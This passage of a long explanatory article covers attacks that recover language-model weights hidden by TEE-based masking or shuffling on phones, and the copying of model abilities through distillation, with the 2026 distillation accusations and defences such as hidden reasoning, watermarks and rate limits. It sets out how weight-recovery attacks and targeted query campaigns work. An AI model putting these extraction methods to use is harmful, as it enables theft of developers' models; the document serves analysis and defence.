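Collapse did work in their tests on LoRO, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak and NNSplitter, which alters about 0.002% of the weights and keeps the originals in the TEE. The attacker again had the public model and up to 1% of the training data. The surrogate models averaged 1.45 times the accuracy of a black-box attack, compared with 1.46 for an unprotected model. The figure was 1.44 against the general form that combined all four ingredients.

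Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing the secrets in these schemes more often can make them weaker, contrary to normal security practice. Several of the schemes change their secrets regularly so that an attacker can't keep collecting information about the same one. But each change gives the phone's owner another disguised version of the same weights, and comparing the versions can reveal what they have in common. A new AACS key at least protected new films, but a new secret in these schemes only protects the same weights again.

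Zhou's group also proposed an extension that mixes columns with each other and rows with each other, so that no column is a copy of just one original. One protected block of BERT took 903 milliseconds to run with the extension, compared with 923 with ArrowCloak. Collapse averaged 1.00 times the black-box figure against the extension, which suggests that the locked weights gave the attacker no benefit.

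The individual results behind that average range from 0.78 to 1.31. An attack that does worse than ignoring the locked weights has probably malfunctioned, and in the case at 1.31 the attacker may still have learned something. More importantly, the researchers did not try to adapt Collapse to the new lock. They acknowledge this and say they do not claim "universal security". ArrowCloak had also done well against the attack it was designed to stop, so this result is only an early indication.

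### Why cheap disguises leak

Ordinary encryption can hide gigabytes of data with a 16-byte key because nobody has to calculate with an encrypted file before decrypting it, so the cipher can destroy every pattern in the file. These disguises fail because they have to leave some patterns intact. The phone's graphics or neural processor has to multiply by the disguised weights, and the TEE has to be able to correct the result. Homomorphic encryption does allow calculation on fully encrypted data, but Saini and colleagues describe it as often too slow for language models.

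The correction must also take much less work than the multiplication, or there is no reason to send the multiplication outside the TEE. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, multiplying one token's data by the weights takes about 16.8 million multiplications. Rescaling the output takes 4,096, and reordering it takes none. A lock that keeps the correction near 4,096 multiplications can reorder columns, rescale them, or add a few shared patterns, but it can't change every weight independently. The attacks on the locked files use the relationships among the weights that such a lock leaves unchanged. The need to save work in the TEE also leads designers to reuse masks.

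GroupCover mixes whole groups of columns, which hides their directions but requires much more computation in the TEE. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this still leaks information, because GroupCover groups columns by similarity rather than at random. An attacker with the public model might therefore guess which columns were mixed together.

Heavier masking has so far needed data-centre equipment. *Maverick* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a test of MOSAIC on one trusted and three untrusted H200 graphics processors. MOSAIC needed the three untrusted processors because its masked weights filled about 290 GB, and those processors took 479 milliseconds per token. Maverick generated answers 10 to 12 times faster, but it offers different guarantees, and its timing excluded preparing the masks. Neither result is much evidence of what a phone could do, except that MOSAIC's stronger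 masking produced weights far too large for one.

A future design may still find a transformation that is quick to undo and leaves nothing useful to an attacker. Wang and colleagues argued that hiding the directions would normally require a full matrix multiplication in the TEE, and then found a way to change them with less computation, although it leaked something else. The designers of any new scheme now need to explain what structure the disguise preserves and why that structure doesn't help an attacker, because testing against earlier attacks can't settle this.

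### What the defenders can say

The four papers made different assumptions, and these decide which models are at risk.

| Attack | Locks attacked | Needs a public relative of the model? | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArrowMatch (Wang and colleagues) | SOTER, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, Tempo, ShadowNet | Yes | Four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters |
| Reused-noise attack (Saini and colleagues) | Simulated TransLinkGuard with stored masks; SOTER's honesty checks | No | Language models with 8 to 405 billion parameters |
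| ArrowRevelio (Liu and colleagues) | ArrowCloak | Yes | BERT, GPT-2, an image-recognition model and the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
| Collapse (Zhou and colleagues) | LoRO, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak, NNSplitter | Yes | Four models with up to 1.54 billion parameters |

The best reply to these attacks is that three of the four need a public relative of the locked model for comparison, and none exists if a company trained its model from scratch and never released a version of it. Wang and colleagues accept that simpler locks may be adequate in that case. Liu and colleagues tested an attack with the wrong public model by comparing a locked GPT-2 with a version someone else had trained independently. They recovered only 0.09% of the weights' original order, and the resulting model did about as well as a coin toss.

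CoreGuard is meant for private models with valuable general abilities. If such a model has no public relative, the published attacks on shuffled weights don't settle whether CoreGuard protects it, because nobody has published a serious attempt to find the order without one. But many companies' models will have a public relative. Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so a small company will usually start from a free one. A larger company that publishes an open version of its private model may supply the relative itself.

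Most of the tests used small models and simple tasks, such as judging film reviews or recognising objects in photographs. A surrogate that sorts reviews as well as the original might still write worse paragraphs. This limits the evidence, but there is little reason to expect larger models to be safer. The reused-noise attack worked at every size tested, and Liu's group predicts from its analysis that ArrowCloak's secret arrow is easier to find in wider matrices, which larger models tend to have.

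Fresh masks defend against the reused-noise attack, but calculating them during each run made the system 37 to 55 times slower in tests by Saini and colleagues. The slowdown may be tolerable for CoreGuard, which needs only one mask per token instead of 32. If the delay shrinks in proportion, the 187-second wait for LLaMA-3 8B's first token would fall to roughly 6 seconds. That is still slow, but a supplier could shorten the wait by preparing some masks while the phone is idle. Fresh masks would not stop ArrowMatch or Collapse, because both attacks use the weights in the file, which the masks don't hide.

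None of these papers reports a theft from a commercial product. The researchers attacked their own copies of the protection schemes, with public models standing in for secret ones, so the practical difficulties of attacking a real phone are largely unknown. An attacker would first have to get control of the operating system, find the protected weights and work out which scheme the supplier had used. But the absence of known thefts is weak evidence that these schemes are secure, because they exist mainly in research papers.

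### One recovered copy is enough

Every customer gets the same weights, so an attack on shuffled or masked weights has to succeed only once. Giving each phone its own secret order would not limit the damage, because once someone has unshuffled the weights on one phone, anyone with a copy can use them without knowing the order.

The recovered model also runs faster than the locked version customers have, and unlike that version, it doesn't need a TEE. In tests by Saini and colleagues, the unlocked copy of LLaMA-3 8B scored 82.34% on a set of mathematical word problems, the same as the original. It produced 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the locked version on the same server.

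## Copying a model's abilities through its answers

Even flawless copy protection has to let the phone's owner ask the model questions and read its answers. That would be harmless for most products, but a rival can use a language model's answers to train another model, which is called distillation. The original model is the teacher and the new one is the student. If the student learns enough, the developer could lose its exclusive hold on the model's abilities even if the protection met the black-box ideal of Goldreich and of Barak and colleagues.

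### What an output gives away

A film's picture and sound are nearly the whole product, so one recording through the analog hole will satisfy most viewers. An ordinary program's output contains very little of the program. Someone with a thousand invoices from an accounting package would still need a programmer to work out the rules that produced them and write the code. The volunteers who built their own *World of Warcraft* servers had to do this kind of work by hand.

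A language model falls between the two. One answer contains very little of the model, just as one invoice contains very little of the accounting package, but training can replace the programmer who would otherwise have to rebuild it. Training adjusts a student model's weights to make the teacher model's answers more likely, and nobody has to understand how the teacher produced them. The student also improves on questions outside the training set, so a large set of answers can be used to rebuild part of the teacher.

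Distillation originally trained a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gave to possible next words. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, the teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and Melbourne 1%. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to their models over the internet don't reveal enough of these probabilities for this method. Their rivals usually have to learn from the text alone.

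### From copied style to copied reasoning

Researchers at Stanford University released an early example, Alpaca, in March 2023. They started with Meta's LLaMA 7B, which could continue a text but had no special training in following instructions. They then trained it on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The project cost less than $600. In the researchers' own blind comparison, Alpaca's answers won 90 times and the OpenAI model's won 89 times.

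*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) gave reasons to distrust such results. Its conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, describes training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of text. Paid raters found the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. But the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style and its readiness to follow instructions, and they remained much weaker than ChatGPT at factual accuracy, programming and problem solving.

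The researchers concluded that a company could protect its lead by building a better base model (the model produced by the long first stage of training on general text). They added that a rival with an equally good base model could easily copy the finished model's behaviour. How much a student model gains from copying therefore depends heavily on what it could already do.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek used R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them with reasoning, and trained six smaller open models on them. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) credits DeepSeek with showing that this simple method can dramatically improve a small model's reasoning. DeepSeek published these scores for R1 and three of the students:

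| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Easier mathematics (MATH-500) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The student models came close to R1 on the easier mathematics test, but the smaller ones fell far behind on the other two tests. The smallest did little better than guessing on the science questions, which each have four possible answers.

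DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model without a teacher, using reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many problems and is rewarded for the attempts that succeed. This version scored 47.0% on the competition problems, compared with 72.6% for the student, so the student learned something from R1's examples that the base model did not readily learn by practising.

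These students were already capable models before DeepSeek trained them on R1's output. All three came from the Qwen2.5 family, which Alibaba had trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, and the two smaller ones started from versions specialised in mathematics. If DeepSeek's examples averaged 5,000 tokens, they came to about 4 billion tokens, less than a four-thousandth of 18 trillion. DeepSeek also owned R1, so it could use R1's full reasoning and discard bad examples, while an outsider might see only the final answers.

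Hiding a model's reasoning can make its mathematical ability much harder to copy. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained a student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on answers from Qwen3-14B. The student scored 67.8% on MATH-500 after training on full answers, but 31.4% after training on answers without the reasoning. Removing the reasoning did not reduce its programming performance. The student models of 2023 may have copied so little problem solving partly because they rarely saw long worked solutions, although their base models were also weaker.

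Student models seem to learn a way of working more readily than facts. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) concludes that distillation of long reasoning mainly teaches a model to work step by step. The worked solutions could contain mistakes, and the questions did not have to be especially varied. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) found a similar difference when distillation came earlier in training. A model valued for its unusual store of facts may therefore be harder to copy, since a rival has to know which facts to ask about.

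Safety training transfers unevenly. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared students of reasoning models with ordinary models trained to follow instructions. The students gave toxic responses to 20.28% of harmless prompts, compared with 17.72% for the ordinary models, and showed substantially more stereotyping. They declined only 8.15% of questions about events after their training data ended, though admitting ignorance would often have been safer. But they protected private information better, leaking it 49.70% of the time under one kind of attack, compared with 96.53% for the ordinary models.

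### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of distilling them without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax generated over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly targeted programming and Claude's ability to use other software, while DeepSeek's prompts concentrated on reasoning and grading answers.

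Anthropic based these attributions on network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. It did report that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Google also reported an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

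Lambert took Anthropic's counts as given and asked how much the exchanges could have helped. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were barely enough for a substantial experiment in training a language model, and he expected them to have a negligible effect. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the other two, much larger campaigns together came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, whereas the comparable set of training examples for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model. He also warned that training on some models' answers unexpectedly makes a model worse, so the number of tokens is a crude guide to the benefit.

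The US government joined the dispute in April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo that the distilled models "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But Kratsios acknowledged that distillers cannot reproduce the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

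In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory on distillation that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data.

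Some of the dates are hard to reconcile. The agencies list models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek had released both V3 and R1 by January 2025 and later updated them. Those updates could explain why the list includes newer models, but not why the period ends in mid-2025.

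The agencies also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert doubts this because the release dates left so little time that Fable 5 "likely had no impact". He argues that distillation now mostly gives a model a start in a new area, after which reinforcement learning contributes more. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that answers from the best models help a student model begin to reason but are far from the main cause of Chinese labs' progress.

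China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry said distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere, including American ones, use, according to the state-run newspaper Global Times (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

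In November Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which appears in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The documents leave little doubt that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is common. In one openly published project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reuters's sources disagreed about how much distillation has helped. A US official said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with US models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

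Counting exchanges or tokens cannot settle that disagreement. Someone would have to train two copies of the same student model, one with the American model's answers and one without, and test both. DeepSeek's experiment with its 32-billion-parameter models is close to this, but it measured the benefit of DeepSeek's own teacher model.

### Contract terms and the law

Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. Restrictions on it come mostly from contracts. OpenAI's terms limit the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid training a competing system without permission. If a customer breaks these terms, the company can close the customer's account or sue. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and another company that later obtains the collected answers may not have agreed.

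Lambert recalls that US academics and small developers used to worry about such terms, but that nobody took action against them. Anthropic accuses the labs of more than breaching terms. It says they used fraudulent accounts and reached Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't sell access. US officials told their Chinese counterparts in July that some of the conduct could be intellectual property theft. The Chinese side said it was open to acting in such cases but made no concrete commitments.

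Anti-circumvention law probably does little to help the supplier of an AI model that runs on a phone, because someone who asks a locked model ordinary questions through its own app has not bypassed anything.

### Distilling a model on a phone

Anthropic recognised the campaigns against Claude by patterns in its traffic, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts. A supplier whose model runs offline on a phone has no traffic to examine. The phone's owner may not need an account, and there is no rate limit unless the supplier builds one in. The supplier could have each phone report its prompts, but then users would lose much of the privacy that local models are supposed to give them.

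The phone is slow, however. Suppose it generates 20 tokens a second and each answer contains 500 tokens, so an answer takes 25 seconds. Collecting 10,750 answers, the number of examples the Shanghai team had, would take about three days. Collecting 800,000 would take about 230 days. If the reasoning and answer together took 5,000 tokens each time, collecting 800,000 would take more than six years on one phone, or about 23 days on 100 phones. A company that wants a valuable model could afford 100 phones, though they would be expensive for a hobbyist.

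An attacker can try to learn more from fewer questions. In *How Vulnerable Are Edge LLMs?*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) grouped questions by topic and had a strong language model write representative ones for each group. They put these to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model whose weights had been rounded to save memory, as they often are on phones. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on its answers to 1,000 questions scored 84.35 on a measure of how closely its text resembled reference answers, compared with 77.97 for a model trained on answers to ordinary questions.

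These scores are weak evidence of ability. The teacher, with its weights rounded to four bits, scored 84.27 on the same measure, and 1,000 answers are unlikely to have made a model a quarter of its size just as capable. An answer can resemble the reference text and still be wrong, as happened with the ChatGPT imitators in 2023. Ding and colleagues do show that rounding the weights is no defence against copying, and that well-chosen questions teach more than random ones.

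For most general-purpose phone models, this effort would be pointless. A rival can download Gemma 4 for free, run as many copies as it likes on fast servers, and train on the answers, which the Apache licence does not forbid. It doesn't need the strongest model either. Lambert notes that teams assembling open sets of reasoning examples have often got the best results by training on answers from a smaller, unexpected model.

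Rivals have more reason to copy specialised models. Li and colleagues see the greatest danger of theft where few comparable open models exist, and mention BloombergGPT in finance and Med-PaLM 2 in medicine. The melanoma app is an even better target for distillation because it is fast. If it examines a photograph in half a second, one phone could label 200,000 photographs in about 28 hours. The rival would need its own skin photographs, but not the laboratory results that made the company's collection valuable.

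The copy might still be poor. In the image-recognition test by Zhang and colleagues, a student that had only a free model and a few answers was far less accurate than the original. A rival with many more photographs would probably do better, but its copy would inherit the app's mistakes, and the rival would have no laboratory results to help find them.

CoreGuard's designers treat distillation as a separate problem, and a lock like theirs can give a device's owner more material for copying the model's abilities than an internet service does. Such a lock leaves most of the calculation in ordinary memory, including the last step, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. An owner who controls the operating system could read those probabilities, along with any reasoning that the app doesn't display. A system that runs the whole model inside the TEE could hide both and release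 only the finished answer.

### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to hide the reasoning, which in Jiang's test cut the student model's mathematics score by more than half. But this also prevents users from checking how the model reached its answer, and attackers may still recover some of the reasoning by asking for it. Anthropic says DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the thinking behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. On a phone, hiding the reasoning helps only if the model's calculations are hidden too.

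Other defences alter the outputs so that they remain useful to people but teach a student badly:

- *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes how the model chooses among possible next tokens.
- *DOGe* (2025) retrains only the model's last layer, so the altered behaviour becomes part of the weights.
- Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, tried several methods, one of which simply instructs a language model to rewrite the reasoning while keeping the answer correct.

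All three teams report that their methods work. Ma and colleagues found that the simple rewriting strongly hindered students without making the teacher's own answers worse. But in *DistillGuard*, Jiang found that paraphrasing the answers barely affected the student, and that adding misleading data mainly made its conversation less fluent. Jiang's attacker did not try to get around the defences, so a determined one might have done even better.

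The results can all be right, because paraphrasing usually preserves the steps of an argument, while the other methods aim to make those steps less useful for training. But *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* found that student models can learn from flawed reasoning, so a few planted errors are unlikely to protect a model. The defence has to disrupt the step-by-step method itself, which people reading the reasoning also need.

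A company that runs its model on servers can limit the harm to honest customers by altering only some answers. The three US agencies recommend subtly changing responses to suspected distillers, though they also say that the Chinese companies check the quality of the data they collect to detect such measures. A company could also mistake an honest customer for a distiller. For example, a hospital that sends thousands of similar questions for a legitimate study could receive worse answers and never find out why.

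*Answer-then-Edit* (2026) proposes giving authorised users the original reasoning and everyone else an edited version. Its designers accept that protection may have to depend increasingly on controlling access and monitoring behaviour. That is difficult on a phone, where the attacker may be an ordinary customer with a valid licence. DOGe's changes could ship with the weights and work offline, but the supplier would probably have to give every customer the same altered model, with its altered outputs.

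Watermarks instead leave a signature in the teacher's outputs that a student picks up during training. The teacher's owner can then query a suspected copy to check for the signature. Ma and colleagues report that they could detect their watermark reliably, with almost no false alarms. This helps against a rival that sells the student to the public, but a company that uses it only internally may never give the owner a chance to test it. Li and colleagues reject watermarks for models on phones for much the same reason. The owner must also be able to act on a detection, and evidence of copying is less useful if the copier never agreed to the owner's terms.

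Since a locked model needs the authorization module for every run, the module could also count requests and stop after a daily limit, even without a connection. The count would have to survive attempts to reset it, for example by restoring an old copy of the phone's storage. At 200 answers a day, collecting 10,750 answers would take 54 days on one phone, and collecting 800,000 would take 40 days on 100 phones. The limit would force an attacker to spend more time or use more phones, but it would also annoy a customer who had a long document to translate, and unlimited free use is one of the attractions of a local model. The same limit would protect the melanoma app better, since few people need to check 200 moles in a day and one phone would take more than two and a half years to label 200,000 photographs.

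### DistilLock

*DistilLock* uses distillation for a legitimate purpose. A hospital might want a model adapted to its patients' records but be unable to send those records to an outside company, while the company might not want to hand over its model. DistilLock puts the company's model on the hospital's own device as a teacher, with a TEE hiding its internals from the hospital. A student model learns from the teacher on that device, so the records never leave the hospital. To save time, DistilLock lets unprotected processors do much of the arithmetic, with the teacher's weights disguised.

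DistilLock's designers report that it prevents model theft and unauthorized distillation. It may well stop someone who copies the disguised weights from using them as a teacher elsewhere, provided that person can't undo the disguise. None of the four papers that attacked disguised weights tested DistilLock, but it faces the same problem of hiding the weights in a way that the TEE can undo with little computation.

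Protecting the teacher model's internals does not control what the authorised student model learns. The hospital is meant to end up with a student that has some of the teacher's abilities, and it can copy that student like any other file unless the student has its own copy protection. If the hospital can also choose the questions freely, it could ask about far more than its own records. The company would need a contract that covers the student, or a limit on what the teacher will answer.
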